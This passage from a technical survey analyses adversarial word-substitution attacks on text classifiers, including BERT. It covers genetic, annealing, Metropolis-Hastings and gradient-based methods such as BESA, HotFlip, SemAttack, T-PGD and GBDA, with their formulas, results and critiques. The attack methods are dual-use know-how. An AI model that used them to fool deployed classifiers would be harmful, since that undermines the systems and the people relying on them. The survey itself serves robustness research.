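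Singh and colleagues tested GAversary against a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, all old designs by 2026. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Measure | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | accuracy, from 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| | words replaced | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
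| | queries | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| AG News | accuracy, from 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| | words replaced | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| | queries | 123 | 27 | 218 |

The accuracies correspond to success rates of 77% on MR and 23% on AG News. GAversary did best against the convolutional network on MR, where it cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. It took 1,547 seconds to attack BERT on MR, compared with 1,484 for BAE and 400 for A2T.

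These results can't show that the genetic search is better, because GAversary also has looser constraints than BAE. The attack also isn't clearly stronger than older ones. In 2019, TextFooler left BERT with a lower accuracy on MR while replacing fewer words, though it was tested on a different copy of BERT and with different filters.

The query counts are surprisingly low for a genetic algorithm. Singh and colleagues give the population as both 60 and 20, and the maximum number of generations as both 20 and 30. Even with the smaller settings, a failed attack would test about 400 texts, and 77% of the attacks on BERT with AG News failed. The average of 218 queries therefore probably leaves out the failures, unless the search stopped earlier than described.

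Singh and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and some of their examples read badly. GAversary changed "portray themselves" to "describes themselves" and "over the screen" to "over per screen", although it should not have replaced "the", which is a stop word. In a news story it replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which keeps the topic but may change the facts. Singh and colleagues recommend the attack for offline security tests, where finding weaknesses matters more than realistic text.

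## Simulated annealing and Metropolis sampling

Greedy search accepts only changes that raise the score, so it can't undo an early choice that later turns out badly. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, more readily at first and less so as the search "cools". The name comes from metalworking, where a metal cools slowly so that its atoms can settle into a stable arrangement.

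### The acceptance rule

Annealing usually minimises a number, such as the probability of the correct label. The search starts from the original text and repeats four steps:

1. Make one random change to the current text and query the victim model.
2. If the number falls, accept the change.
3. If the number rises by $\Delta$, accept the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.
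4. From time to time, lower the temperature.

Suppose an attack on the three-word review has replaced A and B. Restoring A raises the probability of the correct label from 0.60 to 0.75, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. The chance of accepting this change depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | Chance of moving from AB to B when proposed |
|---|---|
| 1000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 3 million |

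From B, the attack can replace C and flip the prediction with two words changed. Local search makes the same escape with one deterministic exchange, whereas annealing depends on random moves. Suppose the temperature stays at 0.1, each proposal switches one random word, and at most two words can be replaced. Annealing then needs about 34 proposals on average to reach BC from the original text. Many of these repeat earlier proposals, since only six edited texts are allowed.

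The temperature has to suit the size of the changes in the objective. If the objective is a probability, it can't rise by more than 1, so at temperatures far above 1 the search accepts almost every change and moves at random. At temperatures close to zero, it accepts only improvements.

### BESA

BESA, the 2021 attack by Yang and colleagues, applied simulated annealing to word substitution. They had noticed that replacing the three most important words sometimes fails to fool a classifier even though replacing only the first and third succeeds, and an attack that replaces words in a fixed order of importance can't skip the second.

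Before it anneals, BESA chooses one replacement for each word:

1. Mask the word and let BERT propose candidates.
2. Drop candidates that have a different part of speech or that bring the sentence similarity below 0.5.
3. Query the text with each remaining candidate, and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most.
4. Rank the words by how much their best candidates lower that probability.

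This ranking resembles the one in PWWS without the saliency weight, and it is equally expensive.

The annealing stage then decides which of the chosen replacements to make. It minimises

$$J(x') = F_y(x') + 0.01 \cdot n(x')$$

where $F_y(x')$ is the probability of the correct label and $n(x')$ is the number of replaced words. A replacement therefore counts as an improvement only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.01.

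The search starts at level $t = 0$ with a temperature of 1000 and makes 20 trials at each level. Each trial replaces a random word ranked between $t+1$ and $4t+1$, so the range widens and moves down the ranking. After each level, $t$ increases by one and the search divides the temperature by $1+t$. It stops when the prediction flips or the temperature falls to 50 or below.

### BESA's results and running time

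Yang and colleagues tested BESA on five datasets: IMDB, MR, SST-2, SNLI and QNLI. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The six victim models were a convolutional network, a recurrent network, BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They did not attack every model on every dataset.

BESA succeeded on 95.95% to 100% of texts in the 21 combinations tested, and no other attack did better in any of them. It also replaced the smallest share of words in 17 of the 21. The table shows results against BERT, with the share of words replaced and the running time for a sample of 1,000 texts per dataset.

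| Dataset | BAE | Particle swarm | BESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.9% (4.8% of words, 2.1 hours) | did not finish | 99.8% (2.7%, 15.6 hours) |
| QNLI | 92.7% (6.6%, 0.7 hours) | 94.4% (6.8%, 47.0 hours) | 98.8% (5.7%, 6.5 hours) |
| MR | 83.2% (14.4%, 0.5 hours) | 92.4% (11.9%, 14.9 hours) | 97.9% (11.0%, 1.8 hours) |
| SNLI | 98.9% (6.3%, 0.3 hours) | 92.5% (6.3%, 1.8 hours) | 99.3% (5.8%, 1.1 hours) |
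| SST-2 | 90.6% (13.3%, 0.3 hours) | 91.3% (12.8%, 6.5 hours) | 98.8% (12.2%, 0.8 hours) |

Particle swarm optimisation processed only 73 IMDB reviews in a week. BESA was faster than the swarm but took between 2.5 and 10 times as long as BAE. Yang and colleagues give running times but no query counts, so these results don't show how well BESA would perform under a query budget.

The two adversarial examples in the paper were easy cases. In one, replacing "colors" with "visuals" changed a recurrent network's prediction from negative with 51% confidence to positive with 98% confidence. The original prediction was so close to even that almost any change favoring "positive" would have flipped it.

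### What the printed algorithm does

The published pseudocode is detailed enough to calculate which temperatures the search uses and how often it rejects a change. The last column assumes the worst possible change, which raises the probability of the correct label from 0 to 1 and replaces one more word.

| Level | Temperature | Words it can replace, by rank | Chance of accepting the worst possible change |
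|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 500 | 2 to 5 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 167 | 3 to 9 | 99.4% |

The next temperature would be 42, below the limit of 50, so the search stops after at most 60 trials. It reaches at most nine words and accepts nearly every change.

The algorithm also has no move that restores an original word. The 20 trials at level 0 all make the same replacement, so 19 of them have no effect. If the prediction hasn't flipped by the end of level 1, there is about a 99% chance that the search has replaced all five top-ranked words. As printed, BESA replaces the most important word, then works through the next eight in a partly random order until the prediction flips, so it isn't really annealing.

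BESA's random order can still find the combination that motivated the attack, because after replacing the top-ranked word it has a one in four chance of choosing the third-ranked word next. But it can't find a combination that leaves out the top-ranked word. In the three-word review, it always replaces A and never restores it, so it can't reach BC. If the rules allow only two replacements, it fails as greedy search does.

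These figures are calculated, and the real program may behave differently. Yang and colleagues put their code in a supplement, which could contain settings that the pseudocode leaves out. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning on AI Model Attacks* (Yang, 2022), tests different values for both temperature limits, the number of trials, the width of the range and the penalty per word. In the printed algorithm, the temperature limits matter mainly because they set how many levels the search visits. The temperature at level $t$ is $1000/(t+1)!$, so it would take seven levels to fall to 0.2, where the search would start to reject many bad changes.

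The reported results are consistent with a limit of nine words. Against BERT, BESA replaced 2.7% of the words in IMDB reviews averaging 236 words, or about six words per review. On MR, it replaced about two. With so few replacements, the choice of candidates probably matters at least as much as the order of replacement.

Yang and colleagues credit BESA's improvement over BAE and BERT-Attack to annealing, but those attacks also choose and filter their candidates differently. BAE normally requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, while BESA requires only 0.5. BESA also ranks words by the effect of their best replacements, whereas BAE ranks them by the effect of deleting them and BERT-Attack by the effect of masking them. The paper doesn't include a greedy search with BESA's candidates and ranking, which would show how much the random order adds.

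### ATGSL

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, used a much lower temperature. Their annealing attack, ATGSL-SA, takes candidates from WordNet and HowNet and, like BESA, keeps the one that lowers the probability most at each position. It minimises

$$F_y(x') + 0.01 \cdot n(x') + 0.1 \cdot (1 - \text{Sem}(x, x'))$$

where $\text{Sem}$ is the sentence similarity given by USE. The third term penalises edits that change the meaning.

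Each step replaces a word at a random position, and the pseudocode sets a limit of 20 steps. The temperature starts at 0.1 and can't fall below 0.01. The search updates the temperature after accepting or rejecting each proposal. The temperature decreases over time, but it rises if the proposed text was more similar to the original than the current text was. This rise makes the search more likely to accept a bad change at the next step.

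ATGSL-SA can therefore reject bad changes. It accepts a worsening of 0.02 about 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 14% at 0.01. The algorithm as printed also never restores a word, so it can't undo a bad replacement once it has accepted one. In the three-word review, it reaches BC only if it chooses B and C before A. Ignoring the similarity term, that happens in a third of runs, and the others end with all three words replaced.

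Li and colleagues recognise that the result depends heavily on the first few choices. They added a learned generator to reduce this problem. To train it, they took successful examples from ATGSL-SA, masked the replaced words and fine-tuned BERT to predict the replacements from the original text and the masked version. The resulting attack, ATGSL-BM, works as follows:

1. Choose random positions and mask them together.
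2. Take the generator's two most likely words for each position and form every combination.
3. Keep the ten texts most similar to the original.
4. Query these and choose the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most.

The generator proposes several words at once, so it can produce combinations that an attack replacing one word at a time would miss. A hybrid, ATGSL-FUSION, runs the annealing search but sometimes discards the current text and continues from one the generator produces.

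The next table gives the ablation results against BERT on MR. Similarity is the USE score, and the time covers the whole test sample.

| Version | Success rate | Similarity | Time (seconds) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing, WordNet only | 89.6% | 0.89 | 7,854 | 79 |
| Annealing, WordNet and HowNet | 94.1% | 0.85 | 8,785 | 72 |
| Generator without fine-tuning | 86.3% | 0.63 | 4,848 | 63 |
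| Fine-tuned generator | 97.4% | 0.79 | 4,032 | 43 |
| Annealing with generator | 98.9% | 0.83 | 8,327 | 87 |

Fine-tuning gave the largest improvement. It raised the generator's success rate by 11 points and its similarity by 0.16, and it reduced the number of queries. Combining the generator with annealing added only 1.5 points and doubled the number of queries.

The query counts for annealing look too low. HowNet gives each word several times as many candidates to test, yet adding it reduced the average from 79 queries to 72. The counts probably leave out the queries used to choose each word's best candidate.

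Training the generator also takes a long time. Li and colleagues collected 40,000 successful examples per dataset. At the speed in the table, the annealing attack would need more than 100 hours to produce them, so the paper's training time of 5.5 hours probably excludes this step. The paper also describes taking 5,000 test texts from each dataset for training and another 1,000 for evaluation, but it lists only 3,000 test texts for MR. If the two groups overlapped, the generator's success rate on MR would be too high.

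Li and colleagues also ran their own version of BESA, which succeeded against BERT on 93.2% of MR texts and 93.3% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97.9% and 99.8% in the original paper. Across five datasets, ATGSL-SA beat this version against BERT by 0.9 to 2.2 points. ATGSL-SA used different candidates and a starting temperature ten thousand times lower than BESA's. Even if annealing explained the whole difference, its contribution would be small.

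Human readers assigned the original label to 90% of ATGSL-SA's adversarial examples on MR, compared with 79% of those from PWWS. The edits can still read strangely. In one film review, ATGSL-SA replaced "father" with "begetter" and "apart" with "asunder".

### Sampling from a target distribution

Annealing looks for the single best text. Metropolis-Hastings attacks use a similar acceptance rule to draw texts at random from a target distribution $\pi$, which gives higher probability to more useful adversarial examples. If the attack proposes moving from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $g(x'|x)$, it accepts the move with probability

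$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x|x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'|x)}\right\}$$

The $g$ terms correct for uneven proposals. If the attack proposes a swap twice as often as its reverse, the rule halves the ratio for that swap, which keeps the difference in proposal frequency from biasing the result. When both directions are equally likely to be proposed and $\pi(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-J(x)/\tau}$, the formula becomes the annealing rule at a fixed temperature.

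Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, wanted texts that read fluently and fool the classifier with few queries. They chose the target

$$\pi(x) \propto LM(x) \cdot C(\tilde{y}|x)$$

The first factor comes from a language model and is higher for more fluent texts. The second is the victim model's predicted probability for some wrong label $\tilde{y}$. The attack pairs an ordinary language model with one that reads the text backwards. Both run on the attacker's own computer, so they use no queries to the victim model.

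In the three-word review, $C$ equals the score. If all the texts are equally fluent and each move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the attack accepts a move from AB to B with probability 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. If restoring A makes the text twice as probable under the language model, the attack always accepts the move.

Fluency can easily dominate this product. A single odd word may make a text ten times less probable, while a classifier score of 0.25 for the wrong label can rise at most fourfold, to 1. A replacement that did both would have at most a 40% chance of acceptance.

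### Fraud's Bargain Attack

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) added word insertions and deletions to substitutions. At each step, the attack chooses substitution with probability 0.6, and insertion and deletion with probability 0.2 each. It then draws a position at random, favouring words whose removal most lowers the victim model's logit for the correct label. New words come from a masked language model and, for substitutions, also from close neighbours in BERT's embedding space.

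The target distribution adds attack strength to similarity instead of multiplying them:

$$\pi(x') \propto R(x') + \lambda \cdot \text{Sem}(x', x)$$

Here $R$ is the usual score until the probability of the correct label falls to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. Below that point $R$ stays constant, so the sampler favors similarity to the original text over lowering the probability further. After a set number of steps, the attack returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

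Adding the two terms makes the rule lenient. If $\lambda$ were 1, proposals were even and both texts had a similarity of 0.9, the attack would accept a move from AB to B 88% of the time. Unlike the printed versions of BESA and ATGSL-SA, the attack can also restore an earlier word, reinsert a deleted one or remove an inserted one.

Ni and colleagues prove that the random changes can turn any text into any other, a property they call aperiodicity but mathematicians call irreducibility. Any early mistake can therefore be undone, but the proof does not limit how many steps this takes. Metropolis-Hastings sampling approaches its target distribution only over a long run, so a short attack is not guaranteed to get close to it.

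The experiments include a version of the attack that makes the same random changes but accepts all of them. The table compares this version with the full attack and two older attacks on victim models from the BERT family. Emotion is a dataset of short messages with six emotion labels. To count as a success, an attack had to keep a USE similarity above 0.5 and change less than 25% of the words.

| Dataset | Accept every change | PWWS | Particle swarm | Fraud's Bargain Attack |
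|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 21.4% | 76.8% | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Emotion | 44.9% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 52.4% | 93.9% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| IMDB | 79.1% | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions propose changes in the same way, so the acceptance rule matters here. Without it, random changes accumulate and can push a text past the limits. But the comparison doesn't show that accepting some bad changes helps. To test that, Ni and colleagues would have needed a third version that accepted only improvements.

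Their other tests suggest that the candidates and the extra kinds of edit explain much of the attack's advantage. On AG News, against a convolutional network, the full attack succeeded on 93.1% of texts, a version with only substitutions on 87.0%, and PWWS on 85.3%. When Ni and colleagues restricted their attack to WordNet candidates, its success rate fell to 55.1%, far below that of PWWS, which also uses WordNet. One likely reason is that PWWS tests every synonym for every word, while a sampler tries only a random selection.

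Fraud's Bargain Attack took 120 seconds per text on Emotion and 159 on IMDB, compared with 0.7 and 3.7 for PWWS. Running times vary too much between papers to support finer comparisons. Ni and colleagues report 167 seconds per IMDB review for particle swarm optimisation, while Yang and colleagues completed 73 reviews in a week, or about 8,300 seconds each.

*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024), a later paper from the same group, uses two algorithms in sequence. The first finds an adversarial example and adapts the number of changed words to each text. The second, a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, makes the changes less noticeable.

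### Annealing with the opposite goal

In *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues combined annealing with a genetic algorithm for the reverse task of changing as many words as possible without changing the prediction or lowering the model's confidence. They call the result a rubbish example, because a human reader can't make sense of it but the model still gives the original label.

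The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with any of 37 prepositions. It maximises

$$v \cdot (n(x') + 2.5 \cdot P)$$

where $n(x')$ is the number of replaced words, $v$ is a scaling constant, and $P$ is the probability of the original label, or zero if the prediction changes. One more replacement is therefore worth a fall in confidence of up to 0.4, as long as the prediction stays the same.

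This genetic algorithm evolves a population of 40 texts for 15 generations. It compares each child with its fitter parent, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would keep every child. It always keeps a child that is at least as good as that parent and applies the annealing rule to a worse one. It then mutates the result and applies the same test again.

The temperature starts at 1000 and falls by 15% each generation, to about 103 in the last one. The effect on the search's selectivity depends on $v$, which the paper does not specify. If $v$ were 1, the search in the final generation would still have a 95% chance of accepting a child with five fewer replacements and the same confidence.

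On average, across five datasets and seven victim models, the attack replaced 94.9% of the eligible words while the models' confidence rose from 94.7% to 97.2%. Input reduction, an older method that uses beam search to delete words, removed 84.8%, and confidence fell to 89.2%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the search method, because the attacks also differ in whether they substitute or delete words.

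One rubbish example turned "Chicago is sophisticated, brash, sardonic, completely joyful in its execution" into "before is as, across, through, up for in its within". The model's confidence that the review was positive rose from 99% to 100%. Input reduction left only "joyful", from which a reader can still tell that the review is positive.

Li and colleagues also found that replacing an important word can raise the model's confidence. In another review, changing "Ultimately" to "Through" raised it by two percentage points. An importance ranking can therefore identify a word that affects the model without showing whether a replacement will raise or lower its confidence.

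## Gradient search in the embedding space

The attacks described so far mostly evaluate a replacement by querying the victim model with it. An attacker with white-box access can instead compute the gradient of the model's loss, which estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny movements in the embedding space, while replacing a word means jumping from one embedding to another. Gradient attacks differ mainly in how they use the gradient to choose these replacements.

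### HotFlip's estimate

A classifier's loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, so raising the loss lowers that probability. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate how much a swap raises the loss. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the two words, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimated gain is

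$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.0), "fine" has (0.8, 0.3) and "decent" has (0.6, −0.1), and $g$ is (−0.5, 1.0). Replacing "good" with "fine" moves the embedding by (−0.2, 0.3), so the estimated gain is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Replacing it with "decent" moves it by (−0.4, −0.1), so the estimated gain is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The attack therefore chooses "fine". If the estimates were exact, "fine" would lower the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.64, and "decent" would lower it to 0.86.

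One forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give $g$ for every position. HotFlip can then score any number of candidates by arithmetic, without more passes. To replace four words in a 20-word text with 8 candidates per word, full greedy search takes 592 queries, while HotFlip takes four forward and four backward passes, plus a final forward pass to check the prediction. A beam of $b$ texts needs up to $b$ times as many passes.

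Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. For whole words, they set strict limits, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and excluding stop words and other forms of the same word. Against a convolutional network trained on SST-2, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the correctly classified texts. For example, one negative review called "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific". *OutFlip* (2021) later used HotFlip's gradient-based estimate, with similar limits, to generate samples for detecting requests outside a system's domain.

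### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old word to the new one. Doubling the distance between the words doubles the estimated gain but roughly quadruples the main error, which comes from the curvature of the loss. Even HotFlip's strict similarity limit allows long jumps, since two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart.

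Adding up estimates made on the original text also ignores how swaps interact, so it would miss the extra effect of replacing B and C together in the three-word review. HotFlip's search reduces this problem by recomputing the gradient after each swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped this update in adversarial training and made all the character changes at once after a single backward pass to save time. Training cut HotFlip's success rate against their character-level classifier from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attribute much of the classifier's remaining weakness to the test-time attack, which used beam search and was stronger than the training attack.

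### Why a small step changes no word

Image attacks take small steps along the gradient. In text, a small step in the embedding space usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word, so the attack has to project that point back to the embedding of a real word.

A step of length 0.1 from "good" along $g$ ends at about (0.96, 0.09). This point is 0.10 from "good" and 0.26 from "fine", so the nearest word is still "good" and the text doesn't change. A step of 0.2 ends at about (0.91, 0.18), which is 0.20 from "good" and 0.16 from "fine", so the attack replaces "good" with "fine". An attack that takes steps of 0.1 and returns to the nearest word after each one never replaces "good".

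The candidate set affects how long a step the attack needs. If the constraints ruled out "fine", a step along $g$ would have to be about 0.95 long for "decent" to become the nearest allowed word. The gradient measured at "good" may be a poor guide over that distance.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) restricted the direction of the step instead. Its perturbation is a weighted sum of unit vectors pointing from the current word to its ten nearest neighbours. Each neighbour's weight is proportional to HotFlip's estimated gain divided by the distance to that neighbour. In the example, this gives 1.11 for "fine" and 0.24 for "decent".

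Sato and colleagues developed the method for adversarial training, where the model can take perturbed vectors directly, without projection. On IMDB, it reduced a recurrent network's error rate from 7.05% to 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for unrestricted perturbations. To produce readable adversarial examples, they found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word the perturbation pointed to. Changing "this" to "that" in a negative review flipped the prediction to positive. Another perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse", a swap that could also change the correct label.

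### SemAttack: optimise, then find the nearest allowed word

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, optimise a perturbation $e^*$ of all the embeddings in a text. An untargeted attack minimises

$$\|e^*\| + c \cdot \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the model's logit for label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. The first term keeps the perturbation small, so most words stay the same. The second falls as the strongest wrong label gains on the correct one, until the wrong label leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

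The attack runs for up to 100 rounds. In each round, it adjusts $e^*$ by gradient descent and then picks the allowed word nearest to each perturbed vector. The next round continues from $e^*$ rather than from the chosen words, so small steps add up. In the example, two steps of 0.1 in the same direction would reach "fine".

The published pseudocode computes the loss on the projected text. This loss stays the same until a word changes and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. The program presumably uses the gradient at the perturbed vectors or some other substitute, but the pseudocode omits this step.

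The allowed words come from misspellings, WordNet synonyms and BERT embeddings. For the BERT embeddings, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words and stored a separate vector for each use of a word, so a word's neighbours depend on its context. For example, "experienced" has neighbours such as "encountered" when it is a verb, and "skilled" and "trained" when it is an adjective.

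The table shows untargeted success rates against BERT and, in brackets, the share of words replaced. The attacks on SNLI changed only the second sentence of each pair.

| Attack and allowed words | Average candidates per word | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | not given | 71.5% (14.9%) | 83.3% (27.0%) |
| SemAttack, misspellings | 5.03 | 42.4% (4.7%) | 21.2% (13.1%) |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 2.38 | 84.6% (6.7%) | 53.8% (14.8%) |
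| SemAttack, BERT embeddings | 4.46 | 91.3% (4.7%) | 90.2% (15.3%) |
| SemAttack, all three | 11.87 | 97.6% (4.3%) | 92.6% (15.6%) |

HotFlip did far better here than in its own word-level test, probably because it had looser constraints. Wang and colleagues say it could use any word in the vocabulary as a replacement. The comparison therefore can't show how much of SemAttack's advantage comes from its search.

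The Yelp task is also easier to attack than the usual two-label version. The model predicts one of five star ratings with only 70.6% accuracy, so an attack can succeed by changing the predicted rating from four stars to five. When the attack had to produce a rating at the opposite end of the scale, the success rate with BERT embeddings fell from 91.3% to 79.7%.

Human readers chose the correct rating for 93.9% of the edited Yelp reviews, compared with 95.6% of the originals. They had only two options, the correct rating and the attack's target, which was usually the opposite rating. A reader could therefore choose correctly even if the edits had shifted the rating the text suggested by a star.

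### T-PGD: accumulate steps, then decode

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, adapted projected gradient descent, a standard image attack. Their version, T-PGD, takes its gradients from a BERT model on the attacker's own computer, which they call the local model. It uses the victim model only for labels. After masking one random word and adding random noise to the embeddings, the attack repeats these steps:

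1. Pass the perturbed embeddings through the lower layers of the local model.
2. Turn the result back into a text with the output layer of a masked language model.
3. If the text is new and more similar to the original than the earlier ones, query the victim model.
4. Stop if the prediction flips, the similarity is above a threshold and the text contains no antonyms of the original words.
5. Otherwise, move the perturbation a small step along the local model's gradient, keep it within a maximum size, and return to step 1.

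Like SemAttack, the attack continues from the perturbed vectors rather than the decoded words. The masked language model also uses the whole sentence to select words, whereas SemAttack finds the nearest word separately at each position.

The similarity rule in step 3 could stop the search early. If an early step decodes to the original text, the similarity is 1, which no later text can exceed. T-PGD succeeded on 93.6% to 99.3% of texts across three datasets and four victim models, so the program probably ignores such cases.

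Yuan and colleagues tested whether the gradient matters by replacing it with random noise of the same mean and variance. Against BERT on SST-2, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 47.5%, and the average similarity from 0.92 to 0.79. The gradient therefore helps much, but random perturbation and decoding alone still succeed on almost half the texts. The experiment doesn't test the paper's claim that small steps work better than HotFlip's single jump. Testing that claim would require both methods to search the same space.

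The loss includes a term that penalises poor reconstruction of the input, to keep the text close to the original. Without this term, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose to 100%, but similarity fell to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity more than doubled.

Even with the term, many edits probably changed the correct label. Three human judges gave the original label to 92% of unedited SST-2 sentences, 68% of T-PGD's examples and 48% of BERT-Attack's. Multiplying T-PGD's success rate against BERT by its 68% share of valid examples gives about 66%, the same as the earlier estimate for the sememe attack. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate.

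Decoding can change a text much more than this. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) encode a whole news story as a vector, take one step along the sign of the gradient and decode the result into a new story. The attack's success rate on AG News ranged from 0% to 27.7%, depending on the original and predicted topics. Even without perturbation, their decoder turned a story about Olympic cyclists into one about cricket. Sooksatra and colleagues accept such changes because the topic stays the same, but the result is no longer a word-level edit.

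### GBDA: optimise a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) avoids projection during the search by optimising probabilities instead of words. Its attack, GBDA, gives each position a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

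If a position has a 70% probability of "good", 20% of "fine" and 10% of "decent", the model receives the vector (0.92, 0.05). If the gradient is still $g$, moving a small amount of probability from "good" to "fine" raises the loss at a rate of 0.4, which matches HotFlip's estimate. GBDA can move the probability gradually and recompute the gradient as it goes.

A text needs definite words, however, so the attack has to optimise mixtures that resemble single words. It uses the Gumbel-softmax distribution, which gives token $j$ at position $i$ the weight

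$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + n_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + n_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Here $\Theta_{ij}$ is an adjustable number, $n_{ij}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. At low temperatures, almost all the weight goes to one token, which is drawn according to the probabilities under $\Theta$. At higher temperatures, the weight is spread more evenly across tokens, which makes the gradient more useful but the inputs less like real text.

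The attack minimises

$$\ell(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot (1 - \text{BERTScore})$$

where $\ell$ reaches zero once a wrong label leads by a set margin. $\text{NLL}$ is the negative log-likelihood under a language model and penalises odd text. The last term penalises differences in meaning.

Guo and colleagues run 100 rounds with ten random mixtures in each. They then draw up to 100 actual token sequences from the final distribution and stop when one fools the model. Each original token starts with a value of 12 or 15 in $\Theta$, and all the others start at zero. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a starting value of 15 gives the original token a probability of 99%, compared with 84% for a value of 12, so the choice affects how many words the search changes.

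GBDA has no candidate sets, so it relies on its penalties alone to preserve the meaning. The published examples show that they sometimes fail. In one entailment pair, the attack replaced "no" with "varying" in "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment, but the edit had reversed the sentence's claim, so the correct label may have changed too. In a news story, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" as the country in accession talks with the European Union.

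The tokens GBDA chooses can also change when the tokenizer processes the resulting text. For example, "jui-" and "cy" can become "juic-" and "y". This happened to about 2% of tokens, and the published results include its effect.

The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. In the transfer version, GBDA optimises its distribution on GPT-2. It then draws up to 1,000 texts from that distribution and tries them on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels.

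| Dataset | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (from 95.1%) | 2.5% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp (from 97.3%) | 4.7% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDB (from 93.0%) | 3.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) |

On Yelp, the transfer version did better than the version with access to BERT's gradients, possibly because it could draw ten times as many texts.

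The older attacks were probably run on different copies of BERT. Guo and colleagues say they tested all the attacks on the same models, but their IMDB figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler exactly match those in the original papers. For AG News, their background section gives BERT's accuracy before BERT-Attack as 94.2%, while their results give 95.1%.

GBDA did much worse when Yuan and colleagues tested it, also with label-only access to the victim. It succeeded against BERT on 77.7% of AG News texts, compared with about 91% in the original transfer experiment, and on only 57.2% of SST-2 sentences. Against XLNet on SST-2, it replaced 45% of the words, three times as many as T-PGD.

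*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) introduces a gradient projection attack and describes GBDA as the only earlier white-box attack on transformer models that its authors knew of.

### Attacking a model whose gradients are hidden

An attacker without access to the victim's gradients can run the gradient search on a local model and hope that the resulting texts also fool the victim. T-PGD and GBDA do this, then query the victim for labels until a text succeeds. Other label-only attacks search an embedding space without using any model's gradients.

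The local model doesn't need to be trained on the same data as the victim. When Yuan and colleagues trained T-PGD's local model on other datasets instead of SST-2, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell only from 97.0% to 93.3% with IMDB reviews and to 96.4% with Amazon reviews.

T-PGD works much better when it can get labels from the victim model during the search. When Yuan and colleagues made adversarial examples for BERT on SST-2 and gave them unchanged to RoBERTa, only 45.3% of T-PGD's examples worked. With labels from RoBERTa during the search, T-PGD succeeded on 94.8% of texts. Examples from particle swarm optimisation, which uses no gradients, transferred almost as well, at 44.7%, compared with only 11.0% for BERT-Attack.

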